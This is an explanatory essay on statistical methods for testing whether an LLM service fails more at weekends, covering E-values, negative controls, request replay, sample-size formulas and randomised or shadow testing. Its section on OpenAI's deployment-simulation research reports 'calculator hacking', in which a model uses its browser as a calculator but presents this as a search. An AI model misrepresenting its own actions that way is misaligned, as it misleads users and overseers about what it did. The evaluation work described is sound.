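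*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends judging whether 1.48 is large by comparing it with the strength of known features, and sets no fixed cut-offs. In this log, hard requests are twice as common at weekends as on weekdays and, on weekdays, six times as likely to fail as simple ones. A hidden feature much weaker than the recorded one could therefore explain the remainder. The long requests in the opening example explained all of it. They were 1.5 times as common at weekends and failed two to six times as often as short ones.

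The E-value describes the worst case, though. A feature with both links at 1.48 explains the whole remainder only if it appears in every weekend request and 68% of weekday requests. A rarer feature would have to increase the risk of failure much more. If it appeared in 20% of weekday requests and 30% of weekend requests, it would have to make failure about 2.5 times as likely. If those shares were 2% and 3%, it would have to make failure about 16 times as likely. People who know the requests can judge whether such a feature exists.

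VanderWeele and Mathur also want analysts to report an E-value for the end of the confidence range closest to no effect. The ratio's 95% range starts at 1.074, which gives an E-value of 1.36. With only the thousand requests per period in the opening table, the range would include 1 and the E-value would be 1, so chance could explain the remainder without any hidden feature. They also warn that even a large E-value offers little reassurance if several important features are missing. This is a concern with requests to a language model, which can be hard because they are vague, long, badly written or about an obscure subject.

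### An outcome the service cannot affect

A negative control can show whether hidden differences exist. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) describe the type needed here as an outcome that the suspected cause does not affect but that is open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. Bell and Redelmeier used control conditions, such as broken hips, for a similar purpose in their study of weekend deaths.

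Many requests to this service might include the user's own code. The operator can check whether that code already contained a syntax error when it arrived. Suppose that, after standardising for the mix of simple and hard requests, 10% of weekday code and 11.5% of weekend code has such an error. The weekend requests then differ in a way that the two categories don't capture, and the 0.7-point remainder is weaker evidence of a fault.

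The first condition can fail if someone who got broken code from the assistant on Saturday pastes it into a new request on Sunday, because the service has then affected the control. Limiting the check to people who haven't used the service for a week would mostly prevent this. The second condition fails if syntax errors have little to do with how hard a task is.

A negative control can also mislead when two biases cancel out, according to *Negative controls*. For example, weekend users might type more carelessly but send shorter programs, so the share of programs with errors stays the same. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what result they will count as no difference.

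Another method estimates how large false differences usually are by using many controls, which here are features of requests that the service can't affect. One application of the method used 37 controls and another used 67. Suppose the operator finds 40, and their weekend-to-weekday ratios vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 6% after allowing for chance. The failure ratio of 1.117 has a standard error of only 2%, so at first it looks far too large to be chance. Once the operator also allows for the 6%, the p-value is about 0.08, which means that a false difference at least this large would turn up in about one comparison in twelve.

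### Running the same requests on both kinds of day

With replay, the operator doesn't have to guess at hidden difficulty. The operator takes a random sample of requests from each period, runs all of them on weekdays and again at weekends, and grades the answers together. Suppose these are the failure rates.

| | Run on weekdays | Run at weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend requests | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Weekday requests | 4.0% | 4.6% |

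In both rows, the same requests fail 0.6 points more often under weekend conditions. In both columns, weekend requests fail 2.1 points more often than weekday requests under the same conditions. These two differences add up to the whole gap of 2.7 points.

Unrecorded difficulty, such as vague wording, can't explain the 0.6 points, because the replay used the same requests. Standardisation predicted that 6.0% of the weekend requests would fail on a weekday, but 6.1% did in the replay, so unrecorded difficulty accounts for 0.1 points of the 0.7-point remainder.

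Running weekend requests on weekdays could also correct the log's estimates for each kind of request. Suppose 12.4% of the hard weekend requests and 1.9% of the simple ones fail when run on weekdays. At weekends, the same requests fail 13.0% and 2.5% of the time, so the service is 0.6 points worse at weekends on both kinds. The gaps in the log were a full point for hard requests and half a point for simple ones, because they were measured against weekday requests, which fail 12.0% and 2.0% of the time. An engineer relying on the log might have wasted time looking for a fault that mainly affects hard requests.

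A design with fewer replays runs each request again only in the other period and takes the remaining two figures from the log. Any constant difference between replays and live requests shifts the gaps in the two rows by equal amounts in opposite directions. If replays fail 0.2 points more often, the gap is 0.4 points for weekend requests (6.3% on weekdays and 6.7% at weekends) and 0.8 points for weekday requests (4.0% and 4.8%), but the average is still 0.6 points.

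Comparing one Saturday with one Tuesday is not enough, however many requests the operator runs. If the service's failure rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two days will typically differ by about 0.4 points for reasons unrelated to the weekend. Averaging over eight weeks reduces that difference to 0.15 points.

The replays also need realistic conditions, because some faults, like the compiler bug in Claude, depend on the other requests in a batch. The operator should therefore mix a small number of replays into live traffic. When that is impossible, a test server can imitate the traffic. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes software that replays recorded agent sessions, keeps the requests in order with the same delays between them, and gradually raises the load.

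In a small test, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the same task over five days that included a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, and the quality of its results stayed roughly stable. This is mild evidence against a large weekend effect, but the averages include only successful runs. Tschisgale and Wulff, who reported weekly rhythms in GPT-4o, suggest also testing models on local machines that no other users share. If the same rhythm appeared there, server load couldn't be the cause.

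### How many requests a replay needs

Suppose first that the operator runs one sample of weekend requests at weekends and a separate sample of weekend requests on weekdays. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. For 6.7% and 6.1%, the formula gives about 26,000 requests per group, or 52,000 answers to grade.

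Running the same requests on both days can reduce this number. Most requests would pass both times or fail both times, so they add little noise to the comparison. If D is the share of requests whose result changes, the number of requests needed is:

n = 7.85 × [D − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 1.8% of requests fail only at the weekend and 1.2% fail only on the weekday, so D is 3%. The operator then needs about 6,500 requests, which produce 13,000 answers to grade. If the two results for each request were unrelated, D would be about 12%, and the operator would again need 26,000 requests.

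Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Pairing removes the noise from choosing different requests, but a model can still both pass and fail the same request on the same day. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that on a test with 164 questions, pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points, while also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to 1 or 2 points.

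An operator can test the whole procedure by running the same requests twice under the same conditions, so that the true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends this null test. If the analysis still finds a difference, something is wrong with the replay, the grading or the statistics.

### A large replay at OpenAI

OpenAI has used replay to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers cut each sampled conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. Graders with fixed instructions then checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers used the same graders on real traffic.

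The forecasts were useful but sometimes far off. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

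To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the answers with different software from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this.

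The weekend test is less prone to such errors because it compares replays with other replays. But if the replay software hides a behaviour entirely, the behaviour will be missing on both days. Leaving out some conversations can also hide a fault. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, as well as those from business accounts and from users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A replay with the same exclusions would miss a weekend fault that affected only attached files.

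### Where replay fails

Requests that use live tools are hard to replay because the world changes. If someone asks on Saturday for that afternoon's football scores, the same search on Tuesday will find more reports. The weekday service would then seem better at answering Saturday's questions even if its search index was no fresher. Tools can also take actions, and an operator shouldn't send a customer's email or delete a file a second time.

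Williams and colleagues handled this by having another language model imitate the tools. They tested the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the imitating model had none of these aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. But an imitated search tool can't show whether the real search index was stale on a Saturday.

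A user who gets a confusing reply may rephrase the question, give up or accept a wrong answer, but the stored conversation contains only the reaction to the original reply. Williams and colleagues replayed one answer at a time because early experiments with several turns had not clearly improved their forecasts. But they were predicting rates of misbehaviour, and replaying single answers may be a worse guide to whether a person eventually completes a task.

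Replay also leaves out the staff who act on the outputs. If more mistakes reach customers at weekends only because the colleague who catches them is off, a replay would show no difference. That result would be correct for the model but would miss the problem in the service as a whole. The limitation is worse when predictions influence outcomes (performativity), because a replay can't show what a doctor would have done after seeing a different prediction.

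### Assigning live requests at random

An operator can't choose which day a live request arrives, but can randomly vary one part of how the service handles it. To test the search index with real users, tools and staff, engineers could refresh a copy on Saturday morning and use it for a random half of that weekend's conversations. If the stale index caused the whole 0.6-point difference, about 6.1% of requests would fail with the refreshed copy and 6.7% with the old one. To test the effect of the missing colleague, the operator could send a random half of weekend answers to a reviewer.

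Assigning whole conversations is better than assigning single requests, because one bad answer can affect the rest of the conversation. The calculated 26,000 per group then refers to conversations, each with one graded result. Reviewers shouldn't know which version produced an answer, or they may check one version's answers more carefully.

When an untested version could do harm, an operator can start with shadow testing, in which the new version processes live requests but nobody acts on its output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk medical uses. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company system that tests new usage limits this way, recording what they would do without blocking any requests. A shadow version can search the same sources at the same moment as the live version, which solves part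 of the problem with tools. Shadow testing can't show how users or staff would respond to the new version's answers.

Many teams first release a change to a small share of users, which they call a canary release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. The test is fair only if that traffic is chosen at random and compared with the remaining traffic from the same hours. An operator who compared Saturday's results with Thursday's in this example would see the failure rate rise from 4.0% to 6.7% even if the new prompt had no effect.

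Two days may also be too short. To detect the difference between 6.1% and 6.7% with a tenth of the traffic in the small group, the operator needs about 15,000 requests in that group and 135,000 in the other. A service with 20,000 requests a day would collect 4,000 in the small group over 48 hours, enough to reliably detect only a rise of about 1.2 percentage points or more.
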